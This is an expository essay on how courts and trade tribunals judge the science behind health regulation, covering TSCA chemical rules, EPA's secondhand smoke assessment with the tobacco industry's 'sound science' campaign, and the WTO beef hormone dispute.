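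The ruling was only one cause. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026), an article in an American Bar Association journal, EPA issued only one final and enforceable section 6 rule on an existing chemical in the act's first forty years. That rule, from 1978, covered polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily compounds that Congress had named in the act itself. EPA had therefore made little use of section 6 for thirteen years before Smith wrote his opinion. The decision defeated the agency's most ambitious attempt, on terms that would have been costly to meet for any other chemical. In the meantime, a chemical already on sale stayed on sale until EPA finished a rule, which favored the manufacturer.

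### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote section 6 in 2016. EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", a phrase that EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) repeats. The evaluation must cover groups who are more exposed or more susceptible than other people. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical enough to remove that risk. EPA can still consider cost when choosing among remedies, but Congress deleted the requirement that the remedy be the "least burdensome".

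The reform also made delay harder. After an evaluation finds unreasonable risk, EPA has one year to propose a rule and two years to issue the final one (Beveridge & Diamond, *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*, 2026). The deadlines do not stop EPA from reopening a rule once it is final. In September 2025 EPA told another appeals court that it would reconsider its final rule on the solvent carbon tetrachloride and expected this to take 18 to 24 months.

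In return, industry's allies in Congress secured conditions on how EPA uses science. The agency must use the best available science and base its decisions on the "weight of the scientific evidence", which means judging all the relevant studies together according to their quality. The act lists factors for EPA to consider in meeting the first requirement, including whether a method suits its purpose, how well the assessors describe uncertainty, and whether outsiders have checked the work. Congress kept the substantial-evidence test for lawsuits.

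The reform did not change the burden of proof or the default. But EPA no longer has to estimate the cost of every less restrictive remedy, so a company that wants to defeat a rule has more reason to attack the risk evaluation.

### A ban that survived without a ruling on its science

EPA issued a second asbestos ban in March 2024, forty-five years after its first notice. The ban covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, including its use in making chlorine. Chrysotile is the only type of raw asbestos known to be entering the country. The ban does not cover the asbestos already in homes, schools and other buildings, which EPA has left to a separate proceeding, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Major Industry Petitioners Withdraw Key Scientific Challenge in Asbestos Litigation* (2026).

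The chemical industry sued because it thought the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers sued because EPA had given interim protection to workers who make titanium dioxide but not to others in chemical plants. Public health groups wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos. The cases ended up together in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had overturned the first ban.

The Trump administration at first planned to reconsider the rule, a process EPA expected to take up to thirty months, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. By June 2026 the administration was defending the ban in court. In a May filing, the American Chemistry Council (2026), the main trade association of US chemical makers, withdrew its request to set aside the risk evaluation but kept its other arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reported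 that it did so because companies were already complying with the requirement in question and would no longer benefit from winning on that point.

At the hearing, a Justice Department lawyer argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was "unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical", according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *ADAO Returns to the Fifth Circuit to Defend the Science* (2026). The judges were more interested in standing, the rule that a person who sues must show a real injury that the court can remedy. They had raised the issue themselves a few days earlier.

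On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban for lack of standing in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). Judge Kurt Engelhardt's opinion noted that the industry groups had devoted one sentence and a case citation to standing in their opening brief, and had not identified a member company or explained how the ban hurt it. The unions and health groups also failed to establish standing. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, called it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive a challenge in an appeals court. The ban is in force, but no court has decided whether the evidence behind it meets the 2016 requirements. For this rule, EPA itself remained the judge of whether the evidence was adequate, largely because its opponents had not proved that they were entitled to sue.

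### Methylene chloride and the return of the court

Another panel of the same court had considered those requirements two months earlier, in a case about methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint removers, degreasers and chemical manufacturing. EPA evaluated it in 2020, during President Trump's first term, and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of 53 uses. That count comes from Bergeson (2026), *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, written for a law firm that advises chemical companies. Under President Biden, EPA replaced the separate findings with a single one for the whole chemical. It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment such as respirators, reasoning that some workers fall outside OSHA's rules and some employers break them. The resulting 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict conditions, including an exposure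 limit of 2 ppm averaged over eight hours, compared with OSHA's limit of 25 ppm.

Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, sued EPA over the rule with support from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amici Curiae* argued that a single finding for the whole chemical overstates the risk and that EPA had ignored the precautions workplaces already take. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that EPA then told the judges it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions.

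The court vacated both the rule and the risk finding on September 15, 2026. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges held that EPA must assess each use separately, and that it had no substantial evidence for assuming that workers go without protection. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), they also found the analysis inconsistent with EPA's duty to use the best available science, and held that the agency cannot dismiss information in the record without a robust justification.

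A survey could show whether workers in a given trade wear respirators, but whether a law should count on respirators is a policy question, because workers who rely on them bear the risk when the equipment fails or an employer does not supply it. By treating the assumption that workers go without respirators as unsupported science, the court made it harder for EPA to choose caution openly. The court's view can also be defended, because if most workers in a trade are protected, a risk estimate that ignores this describes conditions few of them face. EPA can still set a protective limit if it explains why the equipment is not enough.

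The judges also relied on the words "to the extent necessary", which Congress kept when it deleted "least burdensome", and required EPA to match the restriction on each use more closely to its risk. This is less demanding than the step-by-step test of 1991, since EPA need not estimate the cost of every milder remedy, but it lets a court ask again whether a milder restriction would have been enough. Until EPA writes a new rule, the workplace limit is twelve times what the agency set in 2024, although even the 2020 evaluation had found unreasonable risk in most uses.

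The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has used its powers differently. In May 2026 it reviewed a 2024 rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant linked to cancer, and held that EPA had not justified leaving recycling, disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge unregulated. It ordered the agency to tighten the rule or explain the omissions (Borst, *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*, 2026). So the substantial-evidence test can also make EPA regulate more. The court left the rule in force in the meantime because the parties asked it to (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, 2026).

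Whole-chemical findings remain an open question outside the Fifth Circuit. In August 2026 a group of states defended a whole-chemical finding for trichloroethylene, another solvent, in a brief published by the California Attorney General (2026). A challenger may file in any regional appeals court, and when several do, a judicial panel assigns the cases to one court. The outcome can therefore depend on which court hears the case.

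The reform returned some authority to EPA. The agency can now find a risk unreasonable without first proving that regulating it is worth the cost, and in 2024 it banned most uses of chemicals it had failed to ban in four decades. But courts still make the final judgment on the evidence, and the act's "best available science" requirement gives them another ground for rejecting it.

### Rewriting the procedures

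EPA has some control over what counts as an adequate evaluation because it writes the procedures. It has written them repeatedly since 2016, each time following the policy of the administration in office. The 2024 version required a single finding for the whole chemical and barred assessors from lowering exposure estimates on the assumption that workers use protective equipment. In September 2025 the agency proposed to reverse both. The proposal would also let EPA leave out uses and exposures that it considers unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). EPA planned to issue the final version in April 2026.

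The September 2026 ruling has since imposed much of the same approach as an interpretation of the statute, so a later administration could not undo it by rewriting EPA's procedures, at least in the Fifth Circuit. The ruling did not settle how much weight protective equipment should get. A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that EPA could consider equipment when it estimates exposure, when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable, or only when it chooses a remedy. That choice can determine whether there is a rule at all. In its evaluation of 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, EPA found unreasonable risks to workers in 11 uses without counting protective equipment. EPA acknowledges in its own materials that such equipment can reduce those risks, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* noted. If EPA counted the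 equipment when estimating exposure, some of those findings could disappear.

### Formaldehyde and 1,2-dichloroethane

The December 2025 draft on formaldehyde, which replaced the separate cancer estimate with a threshold, depends on the same duties. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, collected supporting comments in *Organizations Around the Country Support EPA's Science-Based Reassessment of Formaldehyde*. The more technical commenters argue that the earlier cancer estimate depends on uncertain associations in studies of exposed workers and ignores evidence on mode of action, the sequence of biological steps by which a chemical causes disease. They prefer experiments in which volunteers breathe measured amounts. They defend the draft's reliance on irritation by arguing that tumors arise only after the chemical has damaged tissue. Several cite the sections of the act on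 best available science and the weight of the evidence.

The industrial hygienists' association AIHA, which has less at stake than the manufacturers, generally supported the draft and noted that, by one estimate, 40 percent of occupational limits aim to prevent irritation. That makes irritation a respectable basis for a limit, but not necessarily the right one for a carcinogen. Volunteers in a chamber can report stinging eyes within hours, but a cancer may take decades to appear, so the experiments support the threshold only if the theory about tissue damage is correct. EPA's own toxicity program concluded in 2024 that formaldehyde also causes myeloid leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, which the theory does not obviously explain. Industry scientists doubt that finding because inhaled formaldehyde reacts in the nose and little of it reaches the marrow. Many of the other comments,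 from farmers, business owners and local politicians, are about jobs and supplies.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, replied in *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) that federal agencies have for decades assumed some cancer risk even at very low doses, and that the draft abandons this principle. It objected that former chemical-industry lobbyists and lawyers now oversee EPA's toxics policy, and predicted that the agency would treat hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer, the same way. These arguments concern precedent and who is judging, and they do not answer the claim about how formaldehyde causes tumors. But the industry's argument faces Wagner's rebuttal problem, because the act does not specify how much evidence for a threshold is enough to displace the more cautious assumption. In October 2026, NRDC still described the reassessment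 as unfinished.

The same appointees have not always sided with the industry. EPA's draft evaluation of 1,2-dichloroethane, a liquid used mainly to make vinyl chloride for plastics, found that many uses endangered workers. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Risk Evaluation for Plastic Chemical Blasted From All Sides* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the American Chemistry Council told the agency the evaluation would fail the best-available-science requirement without significant revision. EPA's final evaluation, announced on May 5, still found an unreasonable risk in 15 uses because of workplace exposure, as Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reported. The agency has until about May 2027 to propose restrictions and about May 2028 to make them final, and the companies can then challenge them in an appeals court.

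## Secondhand smoke: the tobacco industry's campaign to set the standard of proof

The oil, asbestos and solvent companies in the last two cases argued that an agency had failed a test Congress had written. In the 1990s the cigarette maker Philip Morris tried to change the test. It wanted governments to adopt a general rule on how strong evidence of harm must be, which the evidence on secondhand smoke would not have met.

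Secondhand smoke is the smoke that smokers breathe out and the smoke that drifts off a burning cigarette. EPA published a risk assessment of it in January 1993. The agency could not ban indoor smoking, because the 1986 act that required it to research indoor air also barred it from regulating under that act. But a federal finding that secondhand smoke kills would give cities and employers a reason to restrict smoking, and people who cannot smoke at work tend to buy fewer cigarettes.

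### EPA's assessment

Most of the evidence came from married women. EPA collected 30 studies from eight countries of women who had never smoked, and compared those married to smokers with those married to nonsmokers. This comparison gives a relative risk, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so a relative risk of 1 means no difference. EPA pooled the 11 American studies by meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies, and got a relative risk of 1.19. The smokers' wives were thus 19 percent more likely to get lung cancer. If 5 in every 1,000 wives of nonsmokers would die of the disease, about 6 in every 1,000 wives of smokers would.

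EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers, 800 from smoke at home and 2,200 from smoke at work and in social settings. It also placed secondhand smoke in Group A, EPA's category for known human carcinogens, which then included only 15 other pollutants, among them asbestos, radon and benzene.

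Unlike the benzene studies, the secondhand smoke studies measured risk at everyday exposures, so EPA did not have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. But the effect was small enough that chance or a flaw in the studies might explain it.

### The change from 95 to 90 percent

Seven of the 11 American studies included fewer than 45 women with lung cancer, so a few more or fewer cases could change a result. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values for the true risk that fit the data reasonably well. EPA's interval for the pooled American studies ran from 1.04 to 1.35.

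The method used to calculate this 90 percent interval misses the true value one time in ten, and half of the intervals that miss are too high. So if secondhand smoke had no effect, an interval entirely above 1 would still turn up about one time in 20, compared with one time in 40 for the more usual 95 percent interval.

EPA's 1990 draft had used 95 percent confidence intervals. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who advised EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, warned in 1992 that changing the interval partway through made it look as if the agency wanted to influence the result. Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a post on a blog critical of EPA, recounts his objection.

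EPA replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) that it had used one-tailed tests for lung cancer in both public drafts and in the final version. A one-tailed test checks only for an increase in risk, not for a protective effect. Nobody seriously expected secondhand smoke to prevent lung cancer, because smoking causes the disease and secondhand smoke contains many of the same chemicals. A one-tailed test at the 5 percent level corresponds to a 90 percent interval. Both accounts can therefore be true, since the change would have brought the intervals into line with tests that EPA was already using.

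EPA's reasoning justifies testing only for harm. It does not by itself justify accepting a false alarm one time in 20, because the agency could have tested for harm alone and kept the stricter one-in-40 standard. Strong prior evidence from smokers is a fair reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence here, but how much weaker depends on how cautious the agency wants to be. Schachtman Law rightly points out that EPA could have announced the looser test at the start and defended it as a precaution. Instead, the agency presented its finding as a scientific conclusion, an example of what Wagner calls the science charade.

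The choice of confidence level affected the result less than the argument over it suggested. Converting EPA's published interval to 95 percent by the standard formula gives roughly 1.02 to 1.39, which still narrowly excludes 1.

EPA's better argument was the consistency of the results across studies, which did not depend on the pooled figure. Of the 30 studies, 24 found a higher risk among smokers' wives. If the smoke had no effect and each study were as likely to err upward as downward, the chance of 24 or more finding a higher risk would be about 1 in 1,400. All 17 studies that looked separately at the most heavily exposed women found a higher risk among them, and all 14 that tested for a trend found that risk rose with exposure. The American studies were weaker evidence. Eight of the 11 found an increase, but eight or more would do so by chance about one time in nine, and EPA conceded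 that these studies were not conclusive by themselves.

These odds make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a bias shared by all the studies. Some women who said they had never smoked had smoked, and smokers tend to marry smokers, so this misreporting alone would make secondhand smoke look harmful. EPA adjusted for it. Industry consultants also suggested that smokers' wives might have worse diets. EPA answered that risk rose with exposure in Japan too, where people ate little fat, and that none of the six alternative explanations it had checked was likely to account for the results.

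Critics also complained that EPA had left out a 1992 study of Missouri women that found no overall increase in lung cancer risk. That study had appeared after EPA's cutoff date, as had a Florida study that found a 60 percent increase. Both found a higher risk among the women with the heaviest exposure. In 1994 the largest study so far, of women in five American cities and regions, found significantly higher risks from smoke at home, at work and in social settings.

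Lisa Bero, a health researcher and critic of the tobacco industry, accepts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that some of the industry's criticisms were valid and that EPA improved its report in response. The agency's outside panel then unanimously endorsed the report's conclusions. On the evidence available in 1993, EPA was right that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, but it had exposed itself to criticism it could have avoided.

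### The campaign for "sound science"

Historians know a lot about the industry's side because lawsuits and a 1998 settlement with 46 states forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*, Ong and Glantz (2001) used these documents to trace a Philip Morris program that ran in the United States and Europe. The company worked through lawyers and public relations firms, and it brought in other industries and issues to obscure its role.

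The program's best-known product was The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which the public relations firm APCO Associates launched in 1993 and ran for Philip Morris. The coalition was meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. According to *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), UCSF's summary of Ong and Glantz's work, Philip Morris hoped the public would see it as an independent body that happened to reject the evidence on secondhand smoke.

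Bero reports that the tobacco industry worked with the chemical, petroleum, plastics and chlorine industries on its criticisms of how regulators assess the risks of low doses. A broad coalition asking for better science in general would be less plainly defending cigarettes than a cigarette company attacking the smoking studies one by one. It could also attract companies that had their own reasons to want regulators to meet a higher standard, such as a refinery facing a benzene rule.

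In Europe, where governments had not yet restricted smoking as much, Philip Morris promoted a code of "good epidemiology practices" that it had adapted from a draft by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group. Between 1994 and 2000, apparently independent seminars on the code were held in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, and the documents connect Philip Morris to all of them. The company particularly wanted to undermine a large European study of secondhand smoke by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization.

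Much of the code covered practices any epidemiologist would support, such as careful design and honest reporting, but Philip Morris cared about the provision directing officials to disregard relative risks below 2 as too weak to justify action. The European study, published in 1998, found a relative risk of 1.16 for the spouses of smokers and 1.17 for people exposed at work. Neither figure was statistically significant by itself, but under the code officials would have disregarded both even if they had been significant.

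### What a cutoff of 2 would dismiss

Small relative risks do deserve suspicion. A hidden difference between two groups, such as income or diet, can easily produce a relative risk of 1.2 but seldom one of 10. Lawyers also favor 2 as a threshold because at that relative risk, half the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway. Above 2, an exposed patient's illness is more likely than not due to the exposure. At 1.19, the exposure accounts for 0.19 of every 1.19 cases, or 16 percent. Some American judges use this reasoning when one patient sues one company.

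A regulator has a different problem. It needs to know how many people a measure would spare, and 16 percent of a common disease can be thousands of deaths a year. Several well-established hazards fall below the cutoff:

| Hazard | Comparison | Approximate relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and fatal coronary heart disease | smokers and nonsmokers | 1.7 |
| Air pollution and death from any cause | the dirtiest and cleanest of six American cities | 1.26 |
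| Secondhand smoke and lung cancer | wives of smokers and nonsmokers | 1.19 |
| Radon in homes and lung cancer | each additional 100 becquerels per cubic meter | 1.16 |

The rule would have required officials to disregard much of the evidence that smoking itself causes fatal heart disease. Its cutoff would have admitted the flawed Ohio benzene study, which found a fivefold excess of leukemia. Such a cutoff tends to admit evidence about rare diseases with one dominant cause and exclude evidence about common diseases with many causes, even though a modest relative risk can mean far more deaths when the disease is common.

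A fixed cutoff also excludes the rest of the evidence. EPA relied on the chemistry of the smoke, animal experiments and the known effects on smokers, as well as on the studies of smokers' wives. That other evidence makes a relative risk of 1.19 more believable for secondhand smoke than for an exposure without such support. Someone has to judge how much more believable, and the code would have taken that judgment away from officials.

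British American Tobacco (BAT), a rival company, pursued the same end by a different route. In a panel in Bero's chapter, Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks describe how BAT, from 1995 on, considered pressing for a legal requirement that European officials use "structured risk assessment". In a document from about that time, BAT described the challenge as persuading governments to "subordinate policy or judgemental considerations in favour of scientific rigour". The company worked through a Brussels think tank and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies. It considered the 1997 changes to the EU treaty an important victory because it interpreted them as making risk assessment mandatory. Philip Morris had less success with its code, and by late 2000 Ong and Glantz had found no European Union resolution adopting it.

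### The lawsuit

Cigarette makers, tobacco growers' groups, a leaf dealer and a vending company sued EPA in federal court in North Carolina in June 1993. EPA argued that the case should not proceed because its report bound nobody. Judge William Osteen agreed that the report imposed no legal duties but thought its practical effects were large enough for him to review it. The agency that runs the federal government's vehicles had already cited the report when it banned smoking in them.

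In July 1998 Osteen annulled the first six chapters and the appendices, which included the findings on lung cancer, but left the chapters on children's illnesses in place. His decision first addressed the advisory group that the 1986 act required EPA to consult. The group had to include industry representatives, and EPA had not included one from the tobacco industry. Osteen then asked whether a tobacco representative might have changed the outcome, which led him to examine the statistics.

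He found that EPA had chosen studies selectively, departed from its own guidelines and reasoned in a circle by assuming that secondhand smoke was harmful and then using that assumption to justify an easier test of whether it was. He concluded that EPA's usual methods would not have shown a statistically significant link to cancer. Media Awareness Project's *EPA Overstated Cancer Link To Secondhand Smoke*, a reposted news story, quotes his finding that EPA had "disregarded information and made findings based on selective information".

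The charge of circularity is only half right. EPA's assumption rested on studies of smokers, which are separate from the studies of smokers' wives. The conversion above shows that the interval alone does not support Osteen's conclusion about statistical significance, although a different selection of studies might. But Osteen was not merely repeating industry arguments, since many independent scientists had made the same criticism of EPA's methods when the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

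EPA's head, Carol Browner, announced an appeal in September 1998 and described the ruling as a matter of procedure (EPA's *PR Statement by Admin. Browner on Second Hand Tobacco Smoke* (1998)). The appeals court heard the case in June 1999 and decided it three and a half years later. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), Judge Emory Widener threw out the lawsuit without ruling on the science. Courts may review only "final agency action", which must have legal consequences, and Congress had expressly denied the report any regulatory effect. Other agencies and private businesses could choose whether to act on it, and the tobacco companies could have challenged the vehicle rule directly but had not.

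Widener also worried that if pressure on third parties were enough to permit a lawsuit, anyone could sue over almost any government publication. He wrote that complaints about controversial research were "properly challenged through the political process and not the courts". He still thought EPA had failed to explain why it kept the tobacco industry off the committee. Widener smoked all his life and grew tobacco on his Virginia farm, so his ruling is hard to attribute to sympathy for the agency.

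The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which had supported the companies, argued that a federal label saying a product causes cancer can badly damage a business and that the business should be able to contest it. A year earlier, another appeals court had agreed to review the health department's listing of dioxin as a known carcinogen, because that listing triggered duties under other regulations. A company's right to a hearing thus depends on whether a label has formal legal effects, which is a real difficulty because an informal label can drive away just as many customers.

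A second judge, Gladys Kessler, considered the confidence interval in 2006, during the government's fraud case against the tobacco companies. She accepted a government witness's explanation that EPA had applied an ordinary 95 percent standard in only one direction. Schachtman Law correctly objects that the lower end of the interval is the same whatever the interval is called, but the name seems to have affected whether EPA's choice sounded irregular.

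Because the report was not a rule, the lawsuit had no direct effect on where people could smoke. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that the case left the report in doubt until 2002 and delayed protective laws. But the companies could not take every body that assessed the evidence to Osteen's court. California's environmental agency finished its own assessment in 1997. It answered the industry's objections to the federal report and also covered heart disease and harm to fetuses.

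### The Shelby Amendment

Philip Morris also wanted the raw data behind unfavorable studies so that its own consultants could reanalyze it. Bero describes a strategy in which the company would first ask the researchers for the data, then sue for it, and then encourage laws that would force its release.

A law of this kind passed in October 1998, when Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama had a provision added to a huge spending bill and Congress adopted it without a hearing or debate. The provision directed the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The immediate dispute was over air pollution. EPA had tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997, partly because of the six-city study in the table above, and the Harvard researchers who ran the study had refused to release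 records on the participants, whom they had promised confidentiality.

Scientists' organizations objected that the amendment would expose medical information, discourage volunteers and let opponents misread unfinished work. In 1999 the budget office narrowed it to published findings that an agency uses in an action with the force of law, and exempted private medical information and trade secrets. Under that interpretation, the amendment would not have covered the studies behind the secondhand smoke report, because the report had no legal force.

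Baba, Cook and colleagues (2005), in *Legislating "sound science"*, searched the released documents for the tobacco industry's role in the amendment and in the Data Quality Act of 2000. They found that Philip Morris had built coalitions, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted language for both laws. Bero, who worked on the study, lists other tactics from the files, such as commissioning an opinion poll, enlisting fishing companies and utilities to lobby their representatives, and organizing coalitions for upcoming disputes over mercury and methylene chloride.

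The documents are good evidence of what Philip Morris wanted and did, but weaker evidence of why Congress acted. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence when reporting to their employer, and the air pollution dispute would have given Shelby and many businesses a motive even without the tobacco industry's involvement. The documents establish that Philip Morris helped originate the idea, but others who did so may have mattered as much.

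The case for letting outsiders check data is strong, whoever drafted it. OSHA had relied on the Ohio benzene study before its error became known. For the six-city study, the researchers let the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry fund jointly, reanalyze the data under a confidentiality agreement, and in 2000 the institute broadly confirmed their results. The arrangement protected the participants, and neither side controlled the reanalysis.

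The tobacco industry's research is an even better argument for openness. In the 1990s tobacco companies funded a study in Japan to show that many women who said they had never smoked were lying. An industry law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data. When he analyzed all of it, he reached a different conclusion, because the published version had left out data that did not fit. A congressional subcommittee also found altered and fabricated data in another industry-funded study, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking.

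The Shelby Amendment would not have helped with either study, because it covers only federally funded research. Bero made the same complaint about the Data Quality Act in UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005), saying public health groups could not use it against industry science. The argument for covering only federally funded research is that the public has a special claim on research it has paid for. That is a reasonable basis for a law about public money but a poor one for a law about the quality of regulation, since agencies also rely on company studies.

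Rules about method would not be enough to guard against industry influence. Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke and found that an author's connection to the tobacco industry predicted a review's conclusion, while the review's quality did not. The odds of concluding that the smoke was harmless were about 88 times higher for authors with such a connection, with a very wide margin of error, from 16 to 477.

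### Manufacturing uncertainty

In *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (2005), David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran OSHA, and his colleague Celeste Monforton described how companies hire scientists to magnify the doubts in any body of evidence, so that regulators wait for proof that cannot come soon, if at all. They argued that this practice was common and that the tobacco industry had been unusually successful at it. They took their theme from a tobacco executive who had written, "Doubt is our product".

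The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton planned the cigarette makers' response to the cancer evidence in the 1950s. It later advised the asbestos producer Johns-Manville and, in 1974, the plastics industry, after workers who made vinyl chloride developed a rare liver cancer. The plastics makers wanted a looser limit than OSHA had proposed, and the firm told them to say that nobody had demonstrated a hazard at that level. In internal papers, it reminded them that nobody had demonstrated safety either. Both statements were true, but the industry needed the public to hear only the first because it put the burden of proof on OSHA.

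Such a delay can cause harm, as it did with aspirin. By 1980 four studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that struck children recovering from flu or chickenpox and killed about a third of those who developed it. Doctors reported 555 cases that year. Aspirin makers listed 17 flaws in the studies and, with help from the White House budget office, delayed mandatory warning labels for four years. After the labels and a public campaign, the disease almost disappeared.

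Michaels and Monforton's most useful point is that most scientists weigh all the evidence together, as EPA did with secondhand smoke, while their opponents prefer to examine it piece by piece. They prefer this because every study has some flaw, so a strict enough judge can discard the studies one at a time until none remain. Michaels and Monforton thought the Data Quality Act encouraged the piecemeal approach, as did a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which requires federal judges to screen expert testimony for reliability.

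Michaels and Monforton's argument can also be abused. If doubt is suspect whenever a company pays for it, an agency can ignore a sound criticism by pointing to who made it. Kabat's warning about the confidence interval was sound whether or not it suited Philip Morris. Michaels and Monforton had an interest of their own, since most of their project's money came from a fund set up by court order in the silicone breast implant litigation. They disclosed this, and they also criticized activists who demand certainty that a new technology is harmless.

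They proposed that anyone submitting a study to a regulator disclose whether the researchers were free to publish it without the sponsor's consent. Medical journals had already begun to insist on that freedom. At the time, EPA and OSHA did not even have the authority to ask who had paid for a study.

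## Hormone beef and engineered crops: trade tribunals judge national risk assessments

When Philip Morris was promoting its code of practice in Europe, governments there had already accepted a different sound science requirement in a trade treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures. The agreement took effect when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded on January 1, 1995. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. When one country complains about another's rule, a panel in Geneva decides whether the science behind it is good enough, even if an elected parliament passed the rule.

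### What the food safety agreement requires

Exporters had long suspected that governments, after agreeing to lower their tariffs, used health rules to keep out foreign food. The agreement tries to stop this while letting each country choose its own level of protection, meaning how much risk it will accept. That level can be stricter than the international standards set by the Codex Alimentarius, a food-standards body run jointly by two United Nations agencies.

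Article 2.2 forbids a country from maintaining a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires the country to base the measure on a risk assessment. For contaminants in food, this means evaluating the "potential for adverse effects" on health.

Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, allowing a country to adopt a provisional measure on the information it has if it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's quarantine rules for American apples, the WTO's appeal judges held that uncertainty alone does not trigger the exception. The evidence must be too thin to allow an adequate risk assessment, so a large body of conflicting studies may not qualify.

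A WTO panel usually has three members, mostly trade officials and lawyers. Until 2019 either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. A country that loses can keep its law, but the winner can then ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an amount that matches the lost trade.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

American ranchers give growth hormones to about two-thirds of their cattle, because treated animals put on weight faster and eat less feed. Europe began restricting the practice in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), the illegal use of a synthetic hormone in French veal and reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents had alarmed European consumers. The full ban took effect in 1989, covering six hormones, three natural and three synthetic,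 and applied to European farmers as well as imports. The United States responded by imposing 100 percent duties on $93 million of European goods, and in 1996 it took the ban to the WTO. Canada brought a parallel case.

The panel ruled against Europe in 1997, finding that the ban did not rest on a risk assessment, departed from international standards without justification, and drew arbitrary distinctions that amounted to disguised protectionism. In the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body upheld only the first of these findings and rewrote much of the panel's reasoning.

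The Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling that a country whose rule is stricter than the international standard bears the burden of proof. It held that the complaining country must first present a case strong enough to win if unanswered, and only then must the defending country reply. The reversal did not help Europe, because the judges said in a footnote that the United States and Canada had presented such a case.

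They also set a fairly low standard of proof. A risk assessment must reasonably support the measure, but it need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum. It can come from another country or an international organization, and it can adopt a minority view among qualified scientists. It can also consider what happens when farmers misuse a drug, because the relevant risk is the one in the world "where people live and work and die".

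Europe also relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. It argued that the principle had become binding international law and let a country act before all scientists agreed. The United States called it an "approach" rather than a principle. The Appellate Body declined to settle the principle's legal status. It found the idea reflected in Article 5.7 and in the right to choose a level of protection, and told panels to remember that responsible governments often act cautiously when lives are at stake. But it ruled that the principle did not override the duty to assess the risk. Europe had not invoked Article 5.7, which would have meant treating its permanent ban as provisional.

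### What the risk assessment lacked

Europe lost under this lenient test because the studies it submitted did not support the ban. A report by its own scientific committees and two reports by an international expert committee on food additives found that the hormones they covered were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had found that such hormones can cause cancer, but it had not studied the residues left in meat.

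The panel had almost no evidence on one synthetic hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada had assessed and approved the drug but refused to hand over the studies, which they said were confidential. Europe lost on that hormone partly because it lacked evidence that its opponents held.

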